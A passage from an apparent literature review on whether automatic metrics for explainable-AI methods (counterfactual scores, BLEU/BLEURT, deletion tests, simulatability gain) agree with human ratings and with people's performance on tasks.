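| Proximity | Sum of the sizes of the changes | Low | 0.25 |
| Closeness | Average distance from the changed input to its 5 nearest training examples | Low | 0.22 |
| Diversity | Average of 1 − NMI over all pairs of changed features | High | Undefined for one change |
| Oracle score | Model's probability for the new class × a second model's probability for it | High | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 |
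| Trust score | Distance to the nearest other class / distance to the new class | High | 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5 |
| Completeness | Importance of those top 5 features that changed / importance of all top 5 features | High | 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 |

NMI is 0 for two unrelated features and 1 if each fully determines the other. The trust score averages over the three nearest training examples in each class and doesn't measure users' trust.

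Liedeker and colleagues trained classifiers on three datasets to predict whether a mushroom is poisonous, which of seven obesity levels a person has, and whether a patient has heart disease. They used a single method to generate counterfactuals. They then picked 85 that changed the classifier's output and covered a wide range of scores, with 30 each for mushrooms and obesity and 25 for heart disease.

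The analysis covered 167 people from Prolific, who each judged 12 counterfactuals, and each counterfactual had about 24 ratings. Participants said whether the classifier's output was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. Their five answers were closely related, so Liedeker and colleagues averaged them into an overall quality score.

| Data | Correlations |
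|---|---|
| All 85 counterfactuals | Trust score 0.307 with overall quality; the other six measures between −0.1 and 0.1 |
| Mushrooms | Sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity −0.38 to −0.64 with detail, satisfaction and overall quality |
| Obesity | Diversity, trust score and completeness 0.37 to 0.52 with several ratings, including overall quality |
| Heart disease | None statistically significant |

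Diversity correlates with people's judgements in opposite directions on the mushroom and obesity datasets, even though its correlation over all 85 counterfactuals is near zero. A researcher who had validated diversity on one of these datasets would have been wrong to expect the same relationship on the other. The trust score's correlation of 0.307 is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.10 to 0.49.

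It is unclear whether people preferred counterfactuals with higher or lower automatic scores. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely yes) to 4 (definitely no), so low numbers meant good ratings, and Liedeker and colleagues don't mention reversing the scale. Understandability had the lowest average of the five, 1.87, which is easier to believe if low numbers still meant good ratings. In that case, counterfactuals with higher trust scores got worse ratings. But Liedeker and colleagues interpret the negative correlations for mushrooms as a preference for fewer and smaller changes, which is correct only if high numbers meant good ratings. The direction of the scale doesn't affect the strength of the correlations or the disagreement between datasets.

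Liedeker and colleagues then tried to predict the ratings from all 127 combinations of the seven measures, using five kinds of statistical model. They judged the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than always guessing the average rating. Even the best kind of model, a random forest, had an average R² of −0.47. In the case they describe in detail, satisfaction with the heart disease counterfactuals, the best combination used three measures and had an R² of 0.33. Adding more measures made the predictions worse.

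These results are good evidence against a near-perfect proxy but weaker evidence against a moderately useful one. Within each dataset, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.50 or more and was likely to miss smaller ones. Liedeker and colleagues argue that a measure with a correlation below 0.30 would have little practical use anyway, but noise in the ratings could easily put a good measure between 0.30 and 0.50. They describe the reliability of their averaged ratings as modest. If that reliability was 0.5, a measure with a true correlation of 0.60 would have shown a correlation of about 0.42.

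The failed predictions have a similar limitation. Each model was trained on only 20 to 24 counterfactuals at a time, which is very few for combining up to seven measures. Because all the counterfactuals came from a single method, the study also couldn't test whether the measures rank different methods as people would. Most participants were not experts, and someone who knows mushrooms might have judged the same changes differently.

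### Written explanations

Studies of written explanations mostly test scores that compare an explanation with a reference text. These scores include BLEU and ROUGE, which count shared words, and BERTScore and BLEURT, which use a language model to compare meanings and so can give credit for a paraphrase.

Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021), in *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations*, had people explain three diagrams of how events influence each other, such as one in which a burglary or an earthquake can set off an alarm. Other people rated the explanations from 1 to 7 for informativeness and clarity. BLEURT scores correlated most strongly with these ratings, at 0.39 for informativeness and 0.34 for clarity. The correlations for the most common version of BLEU, which counts matching sequences of up to four words, were only 0.13 and 0.10.

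The raters often disagreed, even after Clinciu and colleagues removed explanations that divided them, leaving 142. Agreement on informativeness was 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each explanation had at least three ratings. If we treat 0.38 as the reliability of one person's rating, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.65, which limits any automatic score's correlation with that average to about 0.80. Without noise in the ratings, BLEURT's correlation of 0.39 would be roughly 0.49, so noise explains some of the gap between BLEURT and people's judgements, but not most of it.

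Kayser and colleagues (2021), in *e-ViL*, ran a much larger comparison, using 3,566 explanations that four models wrote for their answers about images. Three people answered each question themselves, then judged whether the explanation justified the model's answer. Of ten automatic scores, BERTScore had the highest correlation with these judgements, at 0.29. The table shows how much the results varied between datasets.

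| Dataset | BLEU-4 | METEOR | BERTScore | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about everyday images (VQA-X) | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Whether an image supports a statement (e-SNLI-VE) | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Questions about film scenes (VCR) | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

METEOR is another score based on matching words. Explanations of film scenes tend to be more complex or speculative, so a good one can differ completely from the reference. Kayser and colleagues themselves used a combination of automatic scores to choose their models' settings, because asking people each time would have cost too much.

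Agreement also depends on which quality people judge. In *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (2022), BLEU and BERTScore matched people's votes on grammar but clearly differed from their votes on whether an explanation was sufficient and concise. For explanations of why a post is hateful, *Chain of Explanation* (2022) found BLEURT correlations of 0.50 with informativeness and 0.41 with clarity, somewhat higher than in Clinciu and colleagues' study.

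### Explanations that cite sentences

HotpotQA is a collection of questions that a system answers from Wikipedia paragraphs, citing the sentences that support its answer. Its leaderboard ranks systems by joint F1, which combines the overlap of the answer and of the cited sentences with what human annotators chose. *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (2020) proposed two scores that need no annotations:

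FARM = share of answers that change without the cited sentences / (1 + share that change without other sentences)

LocA = answers inside the cited sentences / (all answers + answers outside the cited sentences)

FARM is a removal test, while LocA checks whether readers can find the answer in the explanation. In a study with 40 participants, every version of F1 ranked the systems in exactly the reverse of the desired order on at least one human measure. FARM and LocA never reversed the order, but on some measures, such as the time people took, their rankings didn't match the human one. With only three systems to rank, even a useless score would match a given order by chance one time in six.

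Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, followed this up with ten real systems from the leaderboard and five artificial ones, such as one that paired correct answers with random sentences. Each of 75 crowdworkers judged one system on 25 questions. Most rank correlations between automatic scores and human ratings were below 0.5. The automatic scores for answers grouped closely with people's ratings of answer correctness, so the study could detect a strong relationship. No score for the explanations matched a particular human rating as clearly.

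Every automatic ranking put the annotators' own answers and sentences first, but people rated seven of the real systems as more usable. They also rated correct answers shown with every sentence from all ten articles as slightly more usable, although that combination had a joint F1 of only 0.12. Only five people judged each system, so small differences in the ratings could be due to chance. Even so, the result casts doubt on the assumption that users want exactly the sentences that annotators chose.

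Schuff and colleagues also found that joint F1 became less valid over time. Its correlation with human ratings was moderately positive for older systems, but lower and sometimes negative for newer ones. One would expect this if developers had learned to raise the score without improving the explanations. But there were only ten real systems over three years, so each period contained only a few, and the trend could be a coincidence.

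### Where agreement was strong

More recent studies often use a language model as the judge. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), language models and 12 people judged 24 explanations of software failures. The models and people agreed strongly on whether an explanation covered the cause of the failure and helped with fixing it. The models passed about 90% of explanations on brevity, while people passed 58%. *Rule2Text* (2025), which studied explanations of logical rules, found substantial agreement on which explanations were better but less agreement on exact scores.

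People's ratings and automatic scores can also agree because they share a bias. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), longer explanations got higher ratings from both people (correlation 0.46) and language models (0.51). If length itself raises both sets of ratings, they will agree partly for a reason unrelated to content. Researchers can check for this by comparing explanations of similar length.

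Other results are inconclusive. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) found no significant correlation between three language-model judges and a user study, although the highest correlations were about 0.5. The reported p-values imply only about 12 data points, too few to distinguish a useful judge from a useless one.

### How to validate a score

Schuff and colleagues recommend checking every automatic score against human data, such as ratings, response times, eye movements or task performance, before relying on it. A new task may have too few systems for this check, so they accept a grace period in which researchers can only assume that a score works. After that, they recommend retesting the score regularly, because new systems may differ from those in the original study.

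A validation also applies only to a particular group of users. High-school students and machine-learning researchers may need different explanations, and a score that predicts one group's ratings may not predict the other's. In practice, people may rely on a much weaker check, comparing the score with their own judgement. One of nine users interviewed for *ExCritique* (2026), a tool for inspecting scores, said that "if the score is aligned with my judgment, then I trust it." That check is better than none, but it validates the score only for one person and a handful of examples.

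Schuff and colleagues advise researchers to keep collecting human judgements, including written comments, even when they have a validated score. One participant in their study wrote that they had assumed each answer was wrong until the system proved it right. The comment showed that the question about correctness needed rewording, which no correlation would have revealed.

They also recommend reporting several scores without averaging them, and using Pareto fronts to rank systems. A system is on the first front if no other system is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Suppose explanation method A scores 0.9 for faithfulness and 0.3 for ease of reading, B scores 0.5 and 0.8, and C scores 0.4 and 0.7. A and B are both on the first front because each beats the other on one score. C is on the second because B beats it on both.

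Ranking systems by Pareto fronts prevents a high score on one measure from hiding a low score on another, but it can also rank a system highly for a single strength. When Schuff and colleagues ranked the HotpotQA systems this way, using human ratings and response times, the first front included an artificial system that combined the supporting sentences marked by annotators with random answers.

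## Do automatic scores predict how well people perform with an explanation?

People can rate an explanation highly and go on making the same mistakes. To find out whether it helps them, researchers set a task with right and wrong answers and compare people's results with and without the explanation:

usefulness = share of correct answers with the explanation − share of correct answers without it

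If clerks at the bank correctly predict 60% of the model's decisions without explanations and 75% with them (invented numbers), the explanations have a usefulness of 15 percentage points. A negative number means the explanations made the clerks' predictions less accurate. Some researchers instead divide the second share by the first, which gives 1.25.

Whether automatic scores predict people's performance depends on what counts as a correct answer. Researchers may count an answer as correct if it matches the model's output, identifies whether that output is right, or answers the real-world question correctly. An explanation could help people predict the model's output without helping them notice its errors.

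The explanations people say they like can differ from the ones that help them, because readers rarely get to check an explanation as they read it. "The model weighed all of your financial details" sounds reasonable, but it wouldn't help a clerk predict the model's next decision. A table of weights might help her do that, even if it annoyed her.

### Guessing a text classifier's output

The most favourable evidence for automatic scores comes from text. *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) tested highlighted words as explanations of two small neural networks. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other classified newsgroup messages as being about Christianity or atheism. The main automatic score was the average fall in the network's probability as the ten top-ranked words were deleted one by one. Crowdworkers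 saw each text with 10 or 20 words highlighted and guessed the network's output, making 15,300 guesses.

| Highlighting method | Fall in probability, reviews | Correct guesses, reviews | Fall in probability, messages | Correct guesses, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.01 | 52% | 0.01 | 62% |
| LIME, 500 altered copies | 0.21 | 80% | 0.13 | 74% |
| LIME, 5,000 altered copies | 0.24 | 85% | 0.14 | 76% |
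| Gradient | 0.24 | 85% | 0.14 | 79% |
| Deleting one word at a time | 0.24 | 87% | 0.14 | 74% |

The score distinguished random words from real explanations, and a rough version of LIME from a careful one. It did not distinguish between the three best methods, but people also performed similarly with those three.

For single explanations, the agreement was much weaker. On reviews, the correlation between the fall in probability and the share of workers who guessed correctly was between 0.15 and 0.37. It was highest when the network was wrong, where workers couldn't succeed by simply judging the review themselves. On messages, the correlation ranged from −0.16 to 0.34. Nguyen calls these correlations moderate, which overstates them, though only five workers judged each explanation and the noise in their guesses must have lowered the figures.

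An explanation can score well and still be useless, as happened with one message from the atheism newsgroup. The network confidently assigned the message to Christianity because of words such as "thank", "mail" and "seminary". Deleting a few of these words changed the output, so the explanation that highlighted them scored well. Workers saw that the message was about atheism and wrongly guessed that the network had classified it that way. They had no way of knowing that the highlighted words were more common in the Christianity newsgroup.

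The score does detect serious damage to an explanation. In another experiment, Nguyen replaced some of the ten highlighted words in film reviews with random ones. With eight replaced, the fall in probability shrank from 0.26 to 0.04. People also guessed correctly less often: their accuracy fell from 94% to 74% on positive reviews that the network had classified correctly, and from 73% to 52% on positive reviews that it had called negative.

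The baseline was random highlights rather than plain text, and random highlights may worsen workers' performance. The network classified 62% of the sampled reviews correctly, so a worker who ignored the highlights and always named the review's true class would have matched it 62% of the time. Workers with random highlights matched it 52% of the time. The gain over plain text may therefore be smaller than the table suggests.

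### Recognising a face and checking a label

Studies of image explanations have been less encouraging. In *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2021), 62 crowdworkers saw partly hidden photographs of happy and angry faces. Only the pixels that an attribution method ranked highest for an emotion classifier were visible, starting with 5% of the image and rising to 60%. Workers named the emotion or said they didn't know. The automatic score was how well the classifier did on the same masked images.

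People did best with guided backpropagation, then LRP, and worst with the gradient. The differences were largest when about 15% of the pixels were visible. Ranking the methods by the classifier's own results gave no consistent order, and at some mask sizes the classifier did best with the gradient. The paper's title says the two kinds of measure are not correlated, but the paper compares rankings of three methods and reports no correlation coefficient.

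People could also do this task without understanding the classifier. Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation produces heatmaps resembling the output of an edge detector. An outline of a mouth and eyebrows is very helpful for recognising a smile, whether or not the classifier used those lines. The experiment had no condition without an explanation either, so we can't calculate usefulness, as defined above, from its results.

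Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) used a task closer to a real decision in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*. They showed 320 people from Prolific an image with a classifier's label and its confidence, and asked whether the label was right. One group saw everyday ImageNet photographs and another saw photographs of 120 dog breeds. A third of the images had right labels, a third had wrong ones, and a third contained tiny alterations designed to fool the classifier. The table gives people's average accuracy.

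| Shown in addition to the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap from an object detector | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images of the predicted class | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Extremal Perturbation searches for the small part of an image that makes the classifier most confident. The object detector marks whatever stands out in the image, without using the classifier.

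On ImageNet, people performed significantly better with the similar images than with Grad-CAM or the object detector, and their performance didn't differ significantly between the heatmaps. On dogs, Extremal Perturbation and the similar images made people perform significantly worse. A heatmap over a dog's body doesn't help someone who can't tell the breeds apart, and a picture of a nearly identical breed can lead them to accept a wrong label.

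The results look better for unaltered photographs when right and wrong labels are as frequent as in the original ImageNet data. The classifier alone, with a confidence threshold for accepting its labels, was then right in 80.8% of cases. People who saw only the confidence were right in 84.8%, and people who saw heatmaps were right in up to 88.8%. But the object detector's heatmaps helped about as much as the other heatmaps, so the benefit can't have come from information about the classifier.

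Nguyen and colleagues then compared people's accuracy with three scores for how well a heatmap matched a hand-drawn box around the object. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations were 0.22 for IoU, 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.15 for a pass-or-fail version of IoU. All other correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

These scores measure plausibility, so the result isn't evidence about faithfulness. The comparison also covered only photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, because the boxes mark the true object. This meant the right answer was always to accept the label. If a heatmap had led people to accept every label, they would have been right every time, so the correlations can't show whether well-placed heatmaps help people catch mistakes.

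### Learning to predict an image classifier

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran the largest of these experiments, with 1,150 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's outputs, with or without heatmaps, and then predicted its output for seven new images. The new images had no heatmaps, so that participants couldn't read the answer off a heatmap, but they could look back at the examples. Each person saw only one kind of explanation.

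In the first of three tasks, a classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, and participants had to discover this bias. In the second, a classifier separated two families of leaves that non-experts find hard to distinguish. In the third, a standard ImageNet classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes. For the huskies and the foxes, the classifier was wrong in half the examples, so knowing the animals wasn't enough.

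Colin and colleagues divide people's accuracy with explanations by their accuracy without them. The table shows these results converted to percentage-point gains, averaged over the three rounds.

| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | +20.9 | +7.4 | −6.3 |
| Occlusion | +13.3 | +7.4 | −4.5 |
| SmoothGrad | +12.4 | +9.8 | −4.4 |
| Integrated gradients | +9.5 | +8.3 | −1.3 |
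| Gradient × input | +4.1 | +4.5 | −3.2 |
| Gradient | +4.0 | +9.6 | +0.1 |
| Heatmap made without the classifier | −3.0 | +1.6 | −3.8 |

Occlusion covers parts of the image in turn, and SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies. For huskies and wolves, people who saw Grad-CAM, occlusion or SmoothGrad explanations did significantly better than the group without explanations. For leaves, the same was true of people who saw gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients explanations. For foxes, the conditions didn't differ significantly. Grad-CAM had the highest gain in one task and the lowest in another, so nobody could have picked the best method for all three tasks in advance.

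Colin and colleagues compared these results with deletion scores. They found little relation between faithfulness and usefulness, or perhaps a slightly negative one. In the two tasks where heatmaps helped, the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores.

They also tested whether two other factors could explain the differences. The first was the complexity of a heatmap, measured by how well an image file of it compresses. Simpler heatmaps were clearly more useful for the huskies, but the results for leaves were inconclusive. The second was how alike the marked regions of the two classes look, as judged by a program that imitates human perception. This similarity was strongly related to usefulness across the tasks. A heatmap shows which regions the classifier used, but not which features of those regions. If it marks the ears of both kinds of fox, the viewer still doesn't know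 whether the classifier uses their shape, size or colour.

The idea is plausible, but the evidence comes from only three pairs of classes. The foxes differ from the huskies in many ways besides the look of the marked regions, and any of these differences could produce the same pattern. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe a similar problem in medicine, where a heatmap can be entirely faithful and correctly mark a breast lesion but contribute nothing to the diagnosis because the radiologist had already found the lesion.

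### Why the results conflict

| Study | What people did | Automatic score | Relation to performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong Nguyen | Guessed the output with highlights visible | Fall in probability after deleting words | Good across methods, −0.16 to 0.37 for single explanations |
| Biessmann and Refiano | Named the emotion in a masked face | Classifier's results on the same masked face | Clear human ranking, no stable automatic one |
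| Nguyen and colleagues | Judged whether a label was right | Overlap with boxes drawn by people | −0.12 to 0.22 for single images |
| Colin and colleagues | Predicted outputs after studying heatmaps | Deletion | Weak, perhaps negative, across methods |

The studies conflict partly because some compared methods with a wider range of quality than others. Dong Nguyen's comparison included random highlights and a deliberately rough version of LIME, which almost any sensible score would rank last. The image studies compared established methods with each other. On film reviews, Nguyen's three best methods scored between 0.2425 and 0.2440, and a study limited to those three would probably have found no relation between scores and people's performance either. But a narrow range can't explain the weak correlations for single explanations, because those were calculated with the random highlights included.

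These studies also compared few methods. Colin and colleagues used six, and with six, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant, so they could have missed a fairly strong relation within any one task. Biessmann and Refiano used only three. The studies are better evidence that no score predicts people's performance almost perfectly than that the scores are worthless.

Some tasks, such as the one with foxes, were also too hard for any heatmap to help. If no method is useful, a score can't predict which will be most useful, so the fox results shouldn't count against deletion. Colin and colleagues treat their usefulness figures for that task as insignificant.

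Deletion works reasonably well on short texts but can badly misrank explanations of images, as Zheng and colleagues found. The weak relation that Colin and colleagues found between scores and people's performance could mean that faithful heatmaps don't help people, or that deletion is a poor measure of which heatmaps are faithful. A test on a classifier whose workings are already known could distinguish between these two possibilities.

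Automatic scores also agreed most closely with human performance where the score and the human task were most alike. Deleting "wonderful" lowers the network's predicted probability that a review is positive, and a worker who sees "wonderful" highlighted guesses that the network's output was positive. Learning a rule from a few heatmaps and applying it to new images requires much more than recognizing a highlighted word.

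All four studies used classifiers that are simple by 2026 standards, but the more recent experiment in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* supports the same conclusion.

### Can ratings stand in for performance?

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, checked whether asking people to rate explanations leads to the same conclusions as testing them, which takes longer. Thirty-two students predicted a model's outputs before and after seeing explanations, either for sentences from film reviews or for records of people's work and income. There were five kinds of explanation: LIME, a rule, a similar example, a series of changes that flips the output, and a combination of all four.

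LIME improved predictions for the income records by 11.3 percentage points, and similar examples improved predictions about altered inputs by 9.5 points. These were the only significant gains among 20 comparisons, and one significant gain would be expected by chance if no explanation had any effect. All participants first made predictions without explanations, then with them. Colin and colleagues criticise this order in such experiments because people may learn from the first round.

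One failed case shows why a true explanation may not help. The model called "A bittersweet film" positive, and the explanation was a rule with "bittersweet" as the condition for that output. Participants then had to predict the output for an altered sentence in which "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and other words had changed. The rule covers only sentences that contain "bittersweet", so it didn't apply to the altered one.

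Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". The combined explanation was among the highest rated for both kinds of data, but its gains of 3.8 points for reviews and 0.3 for income records were not significant.

Hase and Bansal compared each rating with whether the participant correctly predicted the output for an altered input. A rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for income records. They found no evidence that ratings predict performance, but they don't claim to have ruled out a relation, and both ranges include an increase of five points, which would be substantial. They also measured whether answers were correct, rather than how much the explanation improved them, so an easy question could produce a high rating and a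 correct answer even if the explanation didn't help.

A more recent experiment, in *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), tested whether people are satisfied with explanations that contain nothing new. It asked 189 people in the United States to choose the best age for hypothetical retirees to start claiming Social Security, the state pension. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the right answers. One group of 63 got no explanations. Another got empty ones, such as that filing at 70 produces the most benefits for this person. The third got actionable ones, such as that someone with a long lifespan should file later to increase the monthly payments. All three groups then took a test of ten new cases without help.

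| Average error per choice, in years | No explanation | Empty | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| Test | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

On the test, people who had received actionable explanations made significantly smaller errors than those who had received empty ones (p = 0.0025). The two groups were equally satisfied with the AI agent that gave the explanations, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. The researchers couldn't establish whether the groups found the explanations equally helpful.

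The evidence that actionable explanations beat no explanation is less certain. The 0.35-year difference in error wasn't significant (p = 0.073). The difference in bonus pay was (p = 0.036), but the bonus was zero for all errors of four years or more, so it didn't distinguish between them.

People who found the explanations more helpful did tend to make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.32), as did people who were more satisfied with the practice section (−0.39). Satisfaction with the agent was almost uncorrelated with error (−0.07). Shymanski and colleagues think people rated the explanations according to how well they had done themselves. The design makes this likely, because participants saw their error and bonus after each test case, before filling in the survey.

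### Can a simplified task stand in for a real one?

Performance is a better measure than satisfaction, provided people are tested on the right task. Buçinca and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. According to Shymanski and colleagues, the study found that neither ratings nor success at predicting what a model would do was a good guide to how well people and an AI system worked together. Buçinca and colleagues recommend measuring that joint performance directly.

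Dong Nguyen's crowdworkers and Colin and colleagues' participants only had to predict the model's output. If Buçinca and colleagues are right, even an automatic score that predicted these results perfectly might not identify which heatmaps would lead to better diagnoses in a hospital. Predicting the output is still a suitable test for an auditor, whose job is to know what the model will do. Shymanski and colleagues measured something different, since their participants learned the rules of a pension scheme rather than the behaviour of a model.

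### Checking a score for each task, and the cost

Moshkovitz and colleagues propose treating the usefulness of properties such as sparsity and stability as a hypothesis to test. Researchers would choose a task, measure whether explanations with more of the property improve people's performance at it, and use the automatic score for that task only if they do. The experiment on apartment prices by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues is one such test, and the results differed between two tasks, predicting the model and relying on it sensibly. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider faithfulness necessary in most cases but rarely sufficient.

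A survey of 34 researchers and practitioners by Moshkovitz and colleagues suggests that the present scores have little influence on practice. Twelve had used quantitative measures in a recent project, four had run a user study, and fifteen said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a difficulty. Moshkovitz and colleagues infer that practitioners ignore automatic scores because nobody has proved them relevant to real work, but the survey can't establish the reason. Eighteen respondents had chosen their explanation method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and practitioners may also choose scores for convenience.

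They expect critics to reply that quick work on new methods brings faster progress, and that foundations can come later, as they did in deep learning. They answer that deep learning researchers could see accuracy rising, whereas explainability has no such clear signal of success. That is a good argument for measuring performance on tasks, which would provide one.

The direct cost of testing explanations with lay participants can be small, although Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that evaluation with people is expensive. Colin and colleagues put their cost at about $50 per method for each task. Dong Nguyen paid $0.03 per guess, or about $460 for all 15,300 guesses. A study would need about 29 methods for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 between a score and usefulness. At $50 per method, that comes to $1,450 for one task, which is less than many researchers spend on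 computing. It would be harder to find 29 methods that differ enough to be worth comparing than to fund the study.

Validating a score is harder when the task requires experts. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their ImageNet experiment with 11 machine-learning researchers, whose average accuracy was 68.0% with Grad-CAM and 76.7% with similar images. Eleven people were enough for a rough comparison of two explanations, but far too few to validate a score. A hospital would need radiologists, though simulated participants might replace some of them, and would have to repeat the validation when new explanation methods arrived. If few people perform a task, testing the two or three explanations under consideration on them directly may take less work than validating a score first.

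## Can another model replace the people in a study?

Researchers can also give the participant's task to a model. The model gets the information a person would get, such as a loan application and a feature attribution, and the researchers measure how often it answers correctly. They can cheaply run thousands of trials and repeat them for every new explanation method. The result is still a proxy for how people would perform, because a model may find things in an explanation that people miss, or may not need the explanation at all.

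### Training an agent on the participant's task

Valerie Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, train a separate agent for each kind of explanation they want to test. The procedure has three steps:

1. Generate many examples of what a participant would see, each with the right answer to the participant's question.
2. Train a machine-learning model, the agent, on some of these examples. This corresponds to a practice round.
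3. Test the agent on new examples. Its accuracy shows how much useful information the explanation contains.

At the bank, one agent would learn to predict the model's decisions from applications with attributions, and another from applications alone. The difference between their accuracies would estimate how much the attributions help.

The researchers tried three tasks. The first was forward simulation, for which they already had human results from Hase and Bansal. The second was to judge whether a model's output would rise if one feature increased. The third was to judge whether the training data contained a fault, in which the average age of 38 had replaced the real ages of 10% of high earners. The researchers recruited 80 people for each of the last two tasks, 20 per condition. The table compares the accuracy of people with that of agents in the most favourable setting tested.

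| Task | Explanation | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | None | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Say whether the output would rise | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Detect the faulty data | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
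| | None | 67.3% | 40.7% |

Anchors explains an output with a rule, and a GAM (generalised additive model) adds up a separate contribution from each feature. In the second and third tasks, the explanations that helped the agents most also helped people most. Small differences between agents were a less reliable guide to people's results. In the second task, the agents did slightly better with SHAP than with GAM, and worse with no explanation than with either. People's results were in the opposite order, though the differences between those three groups of people weren't statistically significant. Valerie Chen and colleagues warn against relying on small gaps between agents.

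The agents were also much better than people at using the explanations. With LIME, an agent reached 92.9% accuracy on the second task after only four training examples. Many of the human participants learned to use LIME too, but others never did. An agent's high accuracy therefore shows that the answer can be worked out from the explanation, but a person may still fail to work it out.

A trained agent can even learn an arbitrary code, like the earlier example of full stops for positive reviews and commas for negative ones. Valerie Chen and colleagues recommend testing only explanations that are suitable for people and already score well on measures such as faithfulness and stability. They intend the agents to help choose explanations for a human study, not to replace one.

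### Predicting a model's answers from its explanations

A language model can read a written explanation without special training, so it can take part in a simulation study. But predicting the output being explained would be too easy, because explanations often reveal it, as in "We refused the loan because of her debts."

Yanda Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, avoid this with counterfactual simulation. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The researchers have language models write such related questions, then check whether the model's answers match what its explanation implies:

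precision = related questions where the expected answer matches the model's answer / related questions where the explanation implies an answer

If an explanation implies answers to six questions and the model gives five of those answers, the explanation's precision is 5/6, or 0.83. A second score, generality, is higher when the six questions differ more from each other.

GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is uncommon there. When asked whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca, it answered no. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but misleading about how GPT-4 would answer the second question. On yes-or-no questions, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81 to 84%.

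The researchers paid people to work out the expected answers, and tested whether GPT-4 could do this instead. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other (0.49 against 0.50). The same was true on a second task, choosing the better of two replies to a post (0.30 against 0.27). The older GPT-3.5 agreed with people less on both tasks (0.34 on the first and 0.06 on the second).

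This is good support for using GPT-4 in that role, but the role is narrow. The annotators had passed an exam and followed written rules about what an explanation logically implies. An ordinary user may draw conclusions the rules would not allow. The annotators also agreed only modestly with each other, so GPT-4 had a low standard to meet.

Yanda Chen and colleagues also had people rate how plausible the explanations were, meaning how factually correct and logically coherent. Across four explanations of the same answer-seeking question, plausibility barely correlated with precision (0.02). Different people's plausibility ratings correlated with each other at 0.38, so noise in the ratings can't explain the near-zero correlation. For these models, choosing the explanation that people found most plausible would not have helped them predict what the model would do.

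### What a gain in prediction proves

Precision can be high even if an explanation contributes nothing, because a reader may be able to guess the model's answers without it. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) therefore have a language model, the predictor, guess the explained model's answer to a related question twice. The predictor first sees both questions and the model's answer to the original one, then sees the explanation as well. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same two steps to compare feature attributions put into words with models' own explanations.

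Mayne and colleagues' score is the normalised simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the NSG is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The explanations removed 30% of the predictor's errors, net of any new ones they caused. A negative NSG means the explanations made the predictions worse.

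The study covered 18 language models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, and five predictors. The 7,000 pairs of questions came from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. In a typical pair, the model has to say whether each of two patients, who differ in one or two features, has heart disease. Explanations from all 18 models raised the predictors' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, for an NSG of 11 to 37%. Average NSG was lowest for moral dilemmas (6%) and highest for diabetes (43%).

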